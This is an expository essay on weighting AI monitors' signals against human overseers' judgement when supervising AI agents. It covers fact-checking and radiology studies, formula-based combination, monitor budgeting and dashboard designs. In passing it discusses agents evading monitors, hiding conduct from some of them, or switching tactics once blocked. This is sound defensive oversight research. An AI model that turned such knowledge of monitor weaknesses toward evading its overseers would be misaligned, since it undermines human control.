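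Researchers asked 1,501 people to judge whether 30 statements each were true, with the help of a probability from the language model GPT-4o. They had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true. People could search the web and saw the correct answer after each statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but the two got different statements right. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it.

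To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used a second experiment in which people judged some statements without the AI's help, which let them estimate how much people's own information was worth. People responded to the AI's probability almost as strongly as they should have, but responded far too strongly to their own information. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their slight underuse of the AI.

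An earlier study of radiologists, which Agarwal also worked on, had found the opposite. The radiologists gave their own readings about the right weight and gave the AI much too little. Both groups can be described by the formula

log odds of the judgement = b × log odds from the AI + c × log odds from one's own reading

If the two sources are independent and both outcomes are equally common, b and c should both be 1. The estimates of b and c were 0.8 and 1.6 for the fact-checkers, and 0.26 and 0.87 for the radiologists. The table shows what overseers with the same weights would conclude if half of all tasks were unsafe.

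| Chance that the task is unsafe | Ideal | Like the fact-checkers | Like the radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reading 20%, monitor 80% | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| Own reading 80%, monitor 80% | 94% | 97% | 83% |

Overseers who are overconfident in their own judgement and overseers who distrust the monitor both keep their own view when the monitor disagrees with them. When it agrees with them, the overconfident overseers become too sure and the distrustful ones not sure enough. A company could tell which kind it employs by recording overseers' opinions before and after they see the monitors' results. Overconfident overseers need to see their own error rates, and distrustful ones need to see the monitor's.

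Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. If so, experienced overseers would resemble the radiologists. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies also used different tasks.

A monitor's signal can also change how carefully the overseer reads. The fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certainly true than when it gave a probability of 50%. This did little harm to the quality of their own information overall, but it did some harm on statements that the AI rated very likely false. Overseers who skim every transcript that the monitors rate as safe would be least careful on the tasks where only they could catch what the monitors missed.

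### The case for a formula

A formula applies the same weights every time, and a company can set those weights from measured error rates instead of waiting for each overseer to learn them. Lens model studies show how much consistency alone improves judgement. A researcher can model a judge by fitting weights to the person's judgements, then use the model to make the predictions instead. Psychologists call replacing people with such models "bootstrapping". Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's judgements had an average achievement of 0.55, and estimated that models of the same people would have reached 0.64. The best weights would have reached 0.79, the average predictability.

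A model of the overseer's judgement is useful because a company can build it from the monitors' signals and the overseer's ratings alone, without knowing which tasks were unsafe. But the model also copies the overseer's mistakes. If an overseer gives monitors A and C equal weight, the model will do the same, and more consistently than the overseer does.

Such models had a larger advantage when judges were less consistent, had less expertise, and had no chance to learn during the task. Experts seem to use information that the listed cues don't capture, which shows up as a higher C in the lens model equation (0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices). With the group averages, the equation gives an achievement of about 0.54 for novices and 0.67 for models of them, compared with about 0.48 for experts and 0.50 for models of them. So replacing a skilled overseer with a formula that uses the overseer's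 own weights might gain almost nothing, because losing the overseer's extra knowledge would offset the gain in consistency.

Agarwal and colleagues tested formulas more directly. In their second experiment, people judged statements under five arrangements. In two of these, the AI decided the clearer cases and people judged only the rest.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
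| People see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People see one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI decides clear cases, people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% |
| AI decides clear cases, people judge the rest without it | 74.7% |

The researchers also fitted a formula that combined the AI's probability with people's reported judgements. It was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the people themselves. The difference is a fair estimate of how much accuracy people lost by combining the two sources in their heads. Leaving the clear cases to the AI recovered most of that loss.

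The loss may grow as monitors improve. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, was right on 86.4% of a sample of the same statements. Agarwal and colleagues predict that if people saw its probabilities, responded to them as they had to GPT-4o's, and made the final decision, they would be right only 83.0% of the time. If people decided only the 13.9% of statements on which they are expected to do better than the AI, and the AI decided the rest, accuracy would be 86.7%.

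These figures count every mistake equally, and false statements were far more common in this experiment than unsafe tasks usually are. A company would therefore have to reassess which cases it could leave to a formula alone.

### Choosing which monitors to run

A formula can also determine where to spend money. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) places a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues among analyses that use a monitor's measured error rates to calculate the best setting for a system guarding an AI agent. With several monitors and a limited budget, the calculation has to cover which monitors to run as well as when to act on their output.

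Suppose monitor B costs 5 cents per task, monitor A costs $1, and 1,000 out of a million tasks are unsafe. Running B on every task costs $50,000 and produces 100,600 flags. Running A on the flagged tasks costs another $100,600. Of these, A also flags 630 unsafe tasks and about 1,000 safe ones. Spending the same $150,600 on running A alone on randomly chosen tasks would catch only about 136 unsafe tasks.

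Running A only on the tasks that B flags would not catch the 300 unsafe tasks that B misses, so a company with more money might also run A on some tasks that B did not flag. The company can use a formula to compare these options because the formula specifies how much each signal would change the odds that a task is unsafe. An overseer who chose which monitor to consult for each task would have to make the same comparison thousands of times.

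### What a formula can get wrong

Ray states a theorem that, once the information available before an action is fixed, no combination of monitors can do better than the best likelihood-ratio rule based on that information. A better formula therefore will not help if the agent has evaded every monitor.

Weights based on hit rates are also hard to set, because measuring a hit rate requires tasks known to be unsafe, and real ones are scarce. This is a serious problem for a formula with finely tuned weights, but it is at least as serious for an overseer who learns from experience, because the overseer needs the same cases and will remember them less accurately. A company with few unsafe tasks can start with weights based on rank, or use staged attacks. Ray notes that the mathematical guarantees for such systems depend on the test cases resembling real ones, and that an attacker who changes what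 the monitor sees can break this assumption.

Weights can also go out of date. If monitor A's hit rate fell from 90% to 60%, as in the earlier example, a formula with the old weights would understate the risk of every task on which A is silent by a factor of four. An overseer who hears that the company has changed the agent's underlying model can become more cautious immediately.

The formula may itself cause such a change, because an agent may try something else if the formula blocks its action. Ray shows that records from agents that nobody blocked may not predict how well a system will perform once it starts blocking them. A company would have to keep testing the formula while using it.

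A single score can hide disagreement between the monitors. For example, three independent monitors might have d' values of 2, 1 and 1, with scores rescaled so that safe tasks average 0. On one task, all three return 1.5. On another, the best monitor returns 3 and the others return 0. The formula multiplies the odds that the task is unsafe by about 20 in both cases. If its assumptions are right, the two tasks are equally likely to be unsafe, but an overseer should examine them differently. On the second task, the agent may have hidden its conduct from two monitors, or something harmless may have raised the best monitor's score. The overseer can begin with whatever raised that score.

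The overseer may know something that no monitor measures. In the database case, a colleague might have asked the agent to copy the password. A formula based only on the three monitors wouldn't include this information. But letting overseers overrule the formula whenever they like would bring back the problem seen in the experiments, where people overruled a good aid too often.

One solution is to put the overseer's own reading into the formula. If A, B and C report scores and have independent errors, their combined d' is 4.1. Adding an overseer with a d' of 1.5, whose errors are also independent, raises it to 4.4. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of unsafe tasks caught rises from 85% to 90%, so misses fall by about a third. This requires the overseer to record the reading before seeing the monitors' scores.

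### Three designs for a dashboard

A company could show its overseers only the monitors' separate signals, those signals with each monitor's measured error rates, or one combined score that the overseer can open to see what each monitor contributed. No experiment appears to have compared all three designs, but one can calculate what each requires of the overseer.

The table uses the same monitors, overseer and false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It assumes that the overseer applies the weights with perfect consistency, so it overstates the performance of designs that leave more of the arithmetic to the overseer.

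| Design | What the overseer does | Combined d' | Unsafe tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | Weights the monitors and own reading equally | 3.85 | 78% |
| Signals with error rates | Weights all four sources by rank (4, 3, 2, 1) | 4.31 | 89% |
| Combined score | Gives the score and own reading equal weight | 3.97 | 81% |
| Combined score | Gives the score twice the weight of own reading | 4.35 | 90% |
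| Combined score | Ignores own reading | 4.11 | 85% |

Giving the overseer separate signals is the weakest choice unless the overseer has already learned good weights. But it does not require anyone to measure the monitors' reliability, which may matter for a new monitor that has no record yet.

Showing overseers each source's error rate would be almost as good as showing them a combined score if they used the rates to rank the sources correctly, but the experiments give reason to doubt that they would. Bartlett and McCarley's participants knew that their aid was 93% accurate and still used it poorly. Displays that mark reliable sources improved people's weights but didn't make them ideal, and information about the task has helped only modestly. Individual error rates also don't show which monitors make the same mistakes. A formula can account for that overlap if someone has measured it.

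With a combined score, the overseer no longer has to weigh A against C, only the score against their own reading. In this example the best ratio of the score's weight to their own is about 2.7 to 1, and the overseer improves on the score alone with any ratio above about 1.2 to 1. An overseer with the fact-checkers' weights would use about 1.4 to 1 and get only about a third of the possible improvement. One with the radiologists' weights would use about 0.8 to 1 and do worse than the score alone. Presenting the score more precisely would probably not stop overseers from giving it too little weight, since people did equally well with exact probabilities and with three levels.

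When the overseer opens the score, the panel should show how it was calculated. For a task that only A flagged, it could show a starting value of −10.0 for the base rate, then +6.5 for A's flag, −1.6 for B's silence and −0.8 for C's, all on the base-2 log scale used earlier. The total is −5.9, a probability of about 1.7%. If the overseer had learned that the agent's new model can evade B, they could switch B off and see the probability rise to 4.9%.

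The overseer's reading of the transcript can be included in the same list. Suppose the transcript looked one standard deviation more suspicious than the neutral point. With a d' of 1.5, that reading multiplies the odds by about 4.5, which adds 2.2 to the total and raises the probability to about 7%. Under the earlier costs, this is enough to justify an hour's investigation of the task, which the monitors' signals alone did not.

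Overseers would still sometimes need to overrule the formula, for example when a colleague has authorised the password. The company could ask for a reason each time and later check a random sample of these tasks, along with some where the overseer followed the formula. If overseers who give a particular reason are usually right, the company can add that reason to the formula.
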